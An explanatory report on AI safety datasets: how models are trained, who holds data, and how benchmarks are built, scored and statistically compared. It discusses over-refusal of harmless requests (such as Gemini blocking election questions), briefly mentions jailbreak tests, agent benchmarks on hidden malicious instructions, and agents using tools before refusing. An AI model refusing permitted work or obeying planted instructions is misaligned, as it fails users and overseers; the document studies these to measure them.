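# Datasets for AI safety research and control over valuable training data

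## Kinds of data in AI development and who holds them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, using a procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the predictions improve, rather than writing the rules by hand. AI safety research studies how such models cause harm or help people cause it, and how to prevent that. This research needs its own data, such as test questions, examples of good and bad answers, and records of what people ask chatbots.

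People now disagree about which data safety research lacks and whether data that no rival can obtain gives a firm an advantage. Both answers depend on what the data is and who has it, which is easiest to see by following one model from its first training run to its users.

### One model from start to finish

Most developers publish too little to make this possible. An exception is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released in late 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage. The model is small compared with the commercial models of late 2026, and their developers may well do some things differently, but the order of the stages is the usual one. The amounts below are for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

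| Stage | What goes in | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, computer code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web text and code, synthetic problems and solutions | 100 billion tokens |
| Post-training: worked examples | Prompts with answers to imitate | about 2.27 million examples |
| Post-training: comparisons | A better and a worse answer to the same prompt | 200,000 pairs |
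| Post-training: practice | Tasks that a program or another model can grade | about 105,000 prompts |
| Safety test: XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 450 prompts |
| Safety test: HarmBench | Harmful requests | 320 prompts |

Language models read text in units called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several, so a token averages about 0.8 of an English word. In the Ai2 team's pool of cleaned web pages, 36.5 trillion bytes of text made 8.14 trillion tokens, or four to five characters per token.

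Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and at Ai2 it used over 90% of the computing. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, an open archive. It removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and anything not in English. Then it removed duplicates, which made up three-quarters of what remained. This left about one document in 26. From these the team drew its final mix, dropping the weakest pages and repeating the best ones up to seven times. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs nearly 14%, code about 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

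Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but has had little training in responding to people. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with a smaller and more specialised dataset than pretraining. More than half of Ai2's midtraining mix was synthetic data (text written by a model), including mathematics problems, programs, and questions with answers.

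Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts. The model first learns to imitate worked examples. Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 took about 83,000 of theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and nearly 90,000 from three safety datasets. They generated most of the answers with other developers' models, including DeepSeek R1, a practice called distillation. The model then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Ai2 again used models instead of human raters, taking the better answer in most pairs from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family. Other developers have paid people to choose. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that Anthropic hired and trained a small group of contractors for one widely used preference dataset,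 and that Peking University used 28 annotators for another. In the last step, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, for instance from a program that runs its code against test cases.

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

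The next stage, testing, uses even less data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. HarmBench consists of requests that a model should refuse. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on HarmBench but be useless, so XSTest combines 200 requests that a model should refuse with 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal. Testing also produces data, including the model's answers and a label for each, which in Ai2's case came from a second model. Ai2 also searched its post-training data for passages that overlapped with the tests and removed them to guard against contamination, which is the presence of test items in the training data.

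If each prompt is 100 tokens long, a generous estimate for a question of a sentence or two, XSTest contains 45,000 tokens. The pretraining collection is about 130 million times larger. A few hundred prompts can be enough for a test because it only samples the model's behaviour, whereas pretraining has to supply nearly everything the model knows.

The last kind of data is usage logs, which are records of real conversations and tasks from public use. A company that offers its model as an online service receives every prompt on its own servers. Anyone can download Olmo 3, however, and Ai2 gets no record from people who run it on their own machines. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* put ChatGPT's traffic at around 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT takes about three seconds to receive as many prompts as Ai2 has WildChat examples.

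### Who holds what

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, makes its web archive available for free. By OpenMined's count, more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it. Common Crawl's front page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, reports over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest snapshot is smaller, with 2.2 billion pages, about 768 million of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. The archive over-represents wikis, news sites and blogs, and Ziems and colleagues say it leans heavily towards English.

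Publishers hold the originals of much of this text, along with paywalled archives that a crawler should not reach. Many now want their sites excluded from crawls. Common Crawl keeps a public registry of site owners who have asked not to be crawled. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, found the BBC, the Financial Times and Reuters on it, and a single entry from a trade association that covers more than 900 news websites.

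Far more data has never been on the public web. Employers keep emails, documents and operational logs; hospitals and insurers keep health records; online platforms keep what their users write, watch and buy. OpenMined estimates that AI has so far drawn on less than 0.01% of the world's data. This figure calls for caution because it counts all kinds of data, most of which would be useless for training a language model, and because OpenMined builds networks for sharing private data. Holders often do not know what they have. Quartz reported that a large PC manufacturer had collected readings from its machines for seven years without anyone looking at them. When a data company examined them, it found that two of the 70 fields had been wrong from the start.

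Vendors act as intermediaries between these holders and AI developers. Some collect new data to order. Quartz reports that one of them, the drone-mapping company Spexi, has more than 10,000 pilots photographing North American cities. Others employ people to write, rate and label examples, and a few have begun to broker businesses' internal records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Model Training Notice* that its sources include datasets it buys and non-public datasets it obtains from businesses.

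AI companies hold the usage logs, the post-training data they have commissioned, their private tests and the exact makeup of each training mix. Anthropic used to need users to opt in before it could train on their conversations, but since September 2025 it may do so unless they opt out, as Open Terms Archive recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Academic and non-profit groups hold much less data but publish more of it. WildChat, HarmBench and XSTest are free to download, which is why Ai2 could use them.

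Outsiders often cannot tell what data a company has. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases of downloadable models on 24 requirements for disclosing how pretraining was done. Releases that shared the trained model but not the means to reproduce it met 5.19 requirements on average, while those that also shared substantial data and code met 16.07. Part of that gap arises because the releases were grouped partly by how open they were about data. Comparisons between successive releases in the same model family are more informative, and disclosure fell in 11 of these 24 comparisons and rose in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the data sources and their shares, but its later reports did not. None of the 41 releases met the requirement on overlap between training data and tests.

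The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has published one for Claude Opus 5. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab found 80 such summaries and judged many vague or incomplete. Because the summaries only describe the data, nobody can use them to search for a test question or study a conversation.

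### Holding data, having a right to it, and keeping others out

Saying that a company "owns" its data is incomplete, because one party can hold data while a second has legal rights in it and neither is able to stop a third from using it. Anna Kazlauskas, whose company Vana helps individuals contribute their platform data to AI training, told Quartz that people own such data even when it sits on someone else's server, just as a car park does not own the cars in it. But a car park cannot keep a copy of a car, whereas data can be copied perfectly at almost no cost.

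Common Crawl's archive holds copies of news articles to which publishers claim copyright. Tobitt reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for major US publishers, has sent a lawyer's letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected pages and delete those it already has. Even if the publishers win completely, deleting the archive's copies will not remove the ones AI developers downloaded years ago, so a publisher can have a valid legal right but very little power to stop others from using its articles.

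A company can also control data without having clear rights to it. Users write the prompts in a chatbot's logs and may keep rights in them, but the company can exclude everyone else by keeping the logs on its own servers. A developer can hold data that it has no clear permission to use. For example, Ettinger and colleagues dropped post-training examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, although they already had the files.

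Those who want to keep others from using data have several tools of differing strength. The weakest is robots.txt, a file in which a website states which crawlers may visit which pages. Ai2's own crawler obeys it and does not bypass paywalls, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that technology firms have at times ignored such signals or disguised where their crawlers come from. Paywalls and blocking work better. A seller can go further and promise by contract to supply no one but the buyer. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, object that firms are using such exclusive deals to keep data from others. An ordinary licence lets the buyer hold and use the data but does not prevent the seller from licensing it to a rival.

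### Why the two questions belong together

Safety researchers need to be able to examine data, but it matters little to them who else has it. A firm seeking an advantage needs data that competitors cannot get or cheaply replace, and such data has become more attractive as the supply of unused public text shrinks.

The same few companies hold data that is useful for both safety research and commercial development. A log of real conversations can show how people misuse a model or where it fails someone in distress, and the company can use the same log to decide which tasks to train its next model on. A full list of pretraining sources would let outsiders check a benchmark for contamination, but it would also show competitors part of how the model was trained.

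The data that safety researchers want only partly overlaps with the data that has commercial value. Publishers and hospitals hold text that developers would pay for but few safety researchers have asked to see, while a list of 320 harmful requests has hardly any commercial value. Where the two do overlap, as with a company's exclusive logs and training mixes, the commercial risk of giving researchers access depends on how much lasting advantage the data provides. If the advantage is small, the company gives up little commercially by letting researchers in, and its remaining reasons to refuse are users' privacy, legal exposure and the danger of misuse. If the advantage is large, researchers are asking the company to risk something its competitors would pay to have.

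## How open safety datasets are made and what they measure

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, answers, labels or records that people use to test or improve how safely a model behaves. XSTest and HarmBench, which Ai2 ran on Olmo 3, are two of more than a hundred that anyone can download. Many consist mainly of a file of requests and a rule for marking the answers. The meaning of a score depends on choices the makers made before they tested any model, starting with what they counted as harm.

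### From a harm to a score

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than what it is able to do. This covers both people who want something harmful and people who ask an innocent question, such as the right dose of a drug, where a bad answer could injure them. A dataset of only malicious requests will fail to identify a model that gives dangerous doses.

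Even a narrow label leaves room for interpretation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that "violent wrongdoing" can cover both planning an attack and writing one into a story. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

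*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompts in about half of 144 open datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published the datasets. Writing by hand gives close control over each prompt but produces small datasets, the smallest with 40 prompts. Templates produce much larger ones. HolisticBias, a test of social bias, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make about 460,000 test cases, but their phrasing is limited to those 26 patterns. Other researchers have a language model write the prompts, which is quick but may not reproduce the messiness of what real users type.

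A few datasets take their prompts from real use. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, did this in December 2026 for a safety ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Arena picked 735 requests for hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations.

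Next, the researchers run a model on the prompts and label each answer. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" is cheap, but it records a refusal even when the model apologises and then helps. Human labellers read more carefully but cost more. Yu and colleagues found that the labeller is typically software or another language model, and they used a model for their own small demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health. Its labels exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled answers, a figure that is uncertain by about 15 points either way because the sample is so small. Most of the mismatches arose where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the literal words, which is a serious gap in conversations about suicide.

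If several people label the same answers, the researchers can check how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 5% of answers as unsafe, entirely at random. They will still agree 90.5% of the time, because both will usually say "safe". A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

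If the two labellers agree on 94% of answers, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 94% figure is therefore rather weak evidence that they share an idea of what "unsafe" means.

Labellers often disagree in this field, and dataset makers differ on what to do about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who works on mental health, found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and ran training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer. Another thought the disagreement was worth recording, since a stereotype that offends in one country may mean little in another. Many benchmark makers drop the items on which labellers disagree. This makes the remaining labels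 more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where a model's judgement matters most.

The last step is to turn the labels into a score, and the same answers can give quite different scores depending on how they are counted. Arena ran each of its 735 requests five times on 15 downloadable models. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries on 28.8% of requests. The most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once on 68.3% of requests. If every run had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once on about 95% of requests, so it must have consistently refused some requests and complied more readily with others. The at-least-once rate is more relevant to a persistent attacker, and the per-run rate to someone who asks only once.

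### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index, a current score, illustrates these steps. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched it on 1 December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company first drew up a list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from other firms. The list covers five areas, which are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. From these the company chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context.

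The prompts come from five tests. Four are the company's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth to check whether a model still refuses when the user tries common jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around its safety training.

Artificial Analysis sends the prompts to commercial models through the developers' own services. It runs downloadable models without a separate system to screen for harmful content, reasoning that a motivated attacker would do the same. This is sensible for estimating what an attacker could obtain, but the ranking may compare a commercial product, including any filters its developer has added, with a bare model. A downloadable model offered behind good filters might do better than the index suggests.

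The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate and the compliance rate, with more weight on refusals. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers. Both cover the same types of harm.

The combined score depends on the type of mean. For example, in an ordinary average that counts the refusal rate on harmful requests twice, a model that refuses everything scores (2 × 100 + 0) / 3 = 67. Under a harmonic mean, which falls to zero when either rate does, it would score 0. With the ordinary average, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores (2 × 95 + 80) / 3 = 90. One that refuses 85% and answers 100% also scores 90, although it helps with three times as many harmful requests. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job therefore needs the two rates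 as well as the combined score.

Artificial Analysis left out the disputed harms, which made its labels easier to defend, and it presents the index as a starting point. A high score means a model reliably refuses requests that almost nobody would defend, without refusing too many similar but harmless ones. The index doesn't measure whether the model flatters users or treats groups of people differently.

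### What the open datasets contain

Röttger and colleagues' review remains the most detailed count of open safety datasets. It covers only text datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data, but defines safety broadly, from social bias and bad advice to power-seeking. A keyword search would have returned thousands of irrelevant papers, so the researchers published a list of 44 datasets in January 2024 and asked others in the field what was missing. Their suggestions added 51 datasets, and following the references in the papers behind those 95 added another 49. The final 144 datasets were released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024, more than two-thirds of them in the last two years of that period. The researchers think they probably missed some.

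| Feature | Datasets out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Made only for evaluation | 112 |
| Made of good example conversations for training | 6 |
| English only | 113 |
| Written by hand | 70 |
| Built from templates | 26 |
| Written entirely by a model | 21 |
| All authors from universities or non-profits | 69 |

Researchers have produced far more ways of measuring bad behaviour than examples of good behaviour for models to learn from. The datasets also rely heavily on English, which is a problem because a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Swahili. Translating the prompts doesn't fully solve this, because ideas of what is harmful differ between cultures. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its makers machine-translated the test cases from English.

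Röttger and colleagues' other main complaint is that very few datasets draw on what people naturally ask chatbots. They counted 13 datasets since August 2023 built specifically to get unsafe answers out of models trained to be safe, often with elaborate jailbreaks. Such prompts may resemble a skilled attacker's, but they are of little use for testing how a model treats a distressed or confused person who means no harm. There are also fewer than 144 original collections, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones. An error or bias in an early dataset can therefore turn up in several later ones that appear independent.

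### Which tests developers use

The same review looked at how developers tested the leading models of July 2024. The top 50 entries on Arena's chatbot ranking came from 29 model releases. Developers had published no safety results for 13 of these, including GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time. Of the 16 with results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed tests, and three of those used no others. The 29 releases together used only 14 of the open datasets. The most popular was TruthfulQA, used in eight releases. It tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a test of ability. BBQ, a test of social bias, was used in six.

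Later evidence from a small interview study suggests that companies still rely mainly on private testing. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University conducted the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026. The industry developers they spoke to did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own systems. These developers described internal tests that change constantly and draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One interviewee did not know whether anyone had adopted the benchmark he had published. Another dismissed many company benchmarks as public relations. The study had only five participants, found mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it cannot establish how common these practices are.

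Independent testers are moving towards private items too, partly to avoid contamination. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws on 17 benchmarks that the company writes itself and whose items it does not release. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share of another of its rankings, the Decision Index, from 25% to 45%. It also dropped the open safety dataset WildGuardTest because of saturation, meaning that models scored too well for the test to distinguish between them.

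Open datasets still matter to people outside the large companies. Four of the five tests in the Safety Index began as public ones, and a small laboratory such as Ai2 can compare its model with others at little cost. But a developer that cites an open benchmark in an announcement did not necessarily rely on it to decide whether the model was ready for release.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

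Suppose a model gives five unsafe answers to 100 prompts. The measured rate is 5%, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different count. The usual estimate of the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts. Here it comes to 0.043, or about 4 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The formula is rough when there are so few failures. A better one for small counts, the Wilson interval, gives about 2% to 11%.

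Comparing two models takes many more prompts. Say one gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and the other 3%. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of prompts each model must answer is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 3% one takes about 1,500 prompts per model, at 5% significance and 80% power (7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02²). HarmBench has 320 prompts and XSTest has 200 harmful ones. At a 5% failure rate, their 95% margins of error are about 2.4 and 3 points, larger than the 2-point difference. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 42 of the 144 datasets had 1,000 entries or fewer.

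The calculation treats the two models' answers as unrelated. In practice researchers give both models the same prompts, which reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the most favourable case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails, around 400 prompts would be enough. More are needed if many of the prompts are near-copies. A thousand variations on ten sentences may provide little more information than the ten sentences, because a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the rest. Repeated runs do not replace new prompts either. Arena's five runs per request show how consistent a model is, but the ranking is still based on 735 requests.

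That is enough for some of Arena's comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs and Inkling 2 Small in 3.6%, and a 4.8-point gap over 735 requests is very unlikely to be due to chance. A one-point gap between neighbouring models in such a ranking could easily be due to chance.

### Whether a higher score means less harm

Adding prompts makes a score more precise, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks is mostly about this problem. They classed 170 (81%) as testing only risks that the makers had already identified, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks, and only two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, and 143 (68%) used single exchanges with no follow-up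 from the user. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indications of a trend.

A pass rate counts every failure equally. Only 36 of the benchmarks separated more severe harms from milder ones, and 14 of those justified their scale with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Most pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. To show how much this matters, Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did not refuse and multiplied it by the frequency of such requests in WildChat.

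| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of WildChat prompts | Expected non-refusals per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column shows the results of applying their formula to their own refusal rates and frequencies. The results for violence and sexual content differ from the printed ones, which do not follow from the formula. In use, sexual content would produce about six times as many failures as violence, even though the model does worst on violence in the benchmark. The estimate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does, and 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 explicit stories. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as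 it refuses test prompts, which is doubtful because many test prompts are very unlike real conversations.

Their teenage mental-health benchmark takes the idea further by including each product's number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. This estimate relies partly on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice and is meant as an illustration. It shows that estimating the harm a model does requires information about its use as well as its score.

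Agents add another difficulty because a model can refuse in words after it has already acted. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model used a tool before finally refusing. A test that labelled only the final message would have marked all of these cases as safe. The model complied far more often when it began by using a tool (26.9% of runs) than when it began with text (2.1%).

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 agent safety benchmarks as of early 2026, up from two in 2023. The researchers ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The four benchmarks covered three risks: carrying out a harmful task for a user, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document, and breaking rules to reach a goal. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if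 all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), slightly below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average, so a model near the top of one ranking was no more likely than any other to be near the top of another.

Li and colleagues at McGill University attribute this lack of agreement partly to incompatible methods. The same result would appear if the three risks were largely unrelated, so that a model good at refusing malicious users was not especially good at spotting hidden instructions. The test covered only 12 models, so it could miss moderate agreement. Under either explanation, it is a mistake to call one agent "safer" than another based on a single benchmark, and averaging several benchmarks into one score would hide differences that a buyer needs to see.

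### Training on safety examples and the problem of over-refusal

Only six of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review consist of good conversations for training models. One comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023), which showed that a small amount of such data can be enough. At the time, developers often trained models to follow instructions using examples chosen only for helpfulness, and these models answered harmful requests too. The researchers added a few hundred harmful requests with safe answers, about 3% of the training examples, and the models became much safer while staying about as capable. When the researchers added too many, the models began refusing harmless requests.

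The likely reason is that the examples contain refusals without explanations. If every training prompt containing the word "kill" is paired with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse any prompt with that word. It will then refuse XSTest's harmless question about killing a computer process, but its HarmBench score may well improve.

Later datasets address this problem by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WildJailbreak, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. Some are harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks, and others are harmless requests in the same style that the model should answer, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. Ai2 used nearly 90,000 safety examples to train Olmo 3, about 4% of the model's worked examples. That is far more safety examples than in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment but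 nearly the same proportion, which may be a coincidence because the models and the rest of the training differ in almost every respect.

Some developers have also changed what the examples teach. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used answers written by a model to train models to recall the text of the company's safety rules and reason about it before answering. The models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests, so the trade-off Bianchi and colleagues found is not fixed. In 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 for what it calls safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. A question about the chemistry of fireworks might get a general explanation without quantities. This approach suits requests whose purpose could be innocent or harmful, but it makes labelling harder, because labellers must judge how much help is too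 much instead of checking whether the model refused.

### Attempts at a common standard

Nobody can compare results if every developer picks its own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix this by running 24 models on the same five public benchmarks, including HarmBench, XSTest and BBQ. The five benchmarks cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The project standardised how researchers ran the tests but left their contents unchanged, including any weaknesses.

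MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, created a new safety benchmark called AILuminate, which a large group of researchers and companies described in a 2025 paper. It covers 12 categories of hazard, ranging from violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction to defamation, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons commissioned thousands of prompts and kept the official set private. It uses a group of evaluator models to judge whether each answer breaks a written standard, then awards one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

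Most of the grades compare a system with a reference system based on downloadable models. A system is rated Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference, and Poor if it gives more than three times as many. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% violating answers. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts without a violation to be 95% confident that a system meets it, so a few hundred prompts are too few for a standard of this kind. The grades are easy to understand, but a Good from one year may not equal a Good from another if the reference changes. A system that refused every prompt would earn the top grade, because only violating answers count against it. The 2025 paper lists other limits, including errors by the evaluator models and the use of single exchanges.

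No single standard for safety evaluation has replaced the others. In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* described the field as fragmented, with many studies covering only one medium or a narrow class of attacks, and proposed its own protocol for text and images. The Safety Index followed in December with a different list of harms and formula. The US standards agency, NIST, has published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks, which could make results easier to reproduce even if testers keep choosing different benchmarks.

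Some of this variety is reasonable, since a bank and a children's tutoring service face different risks. Upkeep is a bigger problem. New jailbreaks appear, slang changes, and public test items end up in training data, so a standard needs people who will keep revising it. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers at Carnegie Mellon, and only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of any sign that people were using them.

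## What safety researchers cannot study without company data

Outside researchers can test how a chatbot answers questions about suicide, but only the chatbot's owner has the records needed to find out how many people ask such questions and whether a change to the model helped them. Outsiders also know little about the text used to train most commercial models, or about companies' unpublished safety work.

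### How people use AI systems

In August 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, published *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a detailed case for sharing usage logs. Nicholas argues that researchers had listed many harms that chatbots could cause but could not tell which were happening. NIST defines a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Red-teaming can show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous advice, but not how often anyone receives it.

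Nicholas gives the example of elections. In early 2024, testers found that leading chatbots misstated election law and sent voters to the wrong polling places. Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. This kept some people from being misled, but it also kept others from learning how to register. Nobody could tell which group was larger without knowing how many people had been asking about elections and what they asked.

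Researchers can also use logs to find harms that nobody thought to test for. When teenagers posted videos of themselves eating laundry detergent capsules, journalists and health officials could see the problem and respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally strange, it would do so in thousands of private conversations that outside researchers could not see without the company's logs.

Full access to company logs would give researchers good evidence about what people ask and how models reply, but much weaker evidence about harm. A fraudster and someone whose friend owes them money may send identical requests for an email demanding an overdue payment. The log also ends when the conversation does, so researchers can seldom tell from it whether anyone acted on the advice.

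Nicholas asks companies to build tools that let users donate their chat histories, to publish statistics on use in sensitive areas such as health and education, and to test larger programmes for sharing logs with researchers. Nicholas also proposes that lawmakers protect researchers who collect conversations with the users' permission but without the company's.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for signs of the problem in published research. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The companies'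 safety work increasingly focused on training and testing models before release.

The team then searched titles and abstracts for words about risks after release, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's output. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none of these covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

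The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. The search on behaviour included "sycophancy" and "persuasive", for example, but could easily have missed a paper on emotional dependence. Lack of access also cannot explain why the companies published a smaller share than the universities, since only the companies have the logs. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a firm that publishes evidence of harm from its own product risks lawsuits and bad press. They also blame a preoccupation with extreme future risks. The point about incentives is a better argument for outside access than the paper counts, since it implies that the companies have the least reason to report these harms even though they are best placed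 to study them.

Strauss and colleagues, at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, go further than Nicholas. Under their proposal, which follows the example of trade reporting in financial markets, companies would have to supply event logs, traces of what the system did, and details of the model version and its training for high-risk uses. Academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Strauss and colleagues add that both firms and researchers would need legal protection, because a detailed log can be evidence against the company that supplies it.

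### What public conversation collections offer

Two public collections of about a million conversations each fill part of the gap. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) comes from a free website, the forerunner of today's Arena, where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. The terms of use allowed the team to release the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) comes from a free service on Hugging Face, where the team paid for visitors' access to OpenAI's models. Visitors had to agree twice, the second time specifically to the publication of their data.

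| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Internet addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, with about half the conversations on Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Share in English | 78% | 53% |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.1% (from a sample) | 6.1% |

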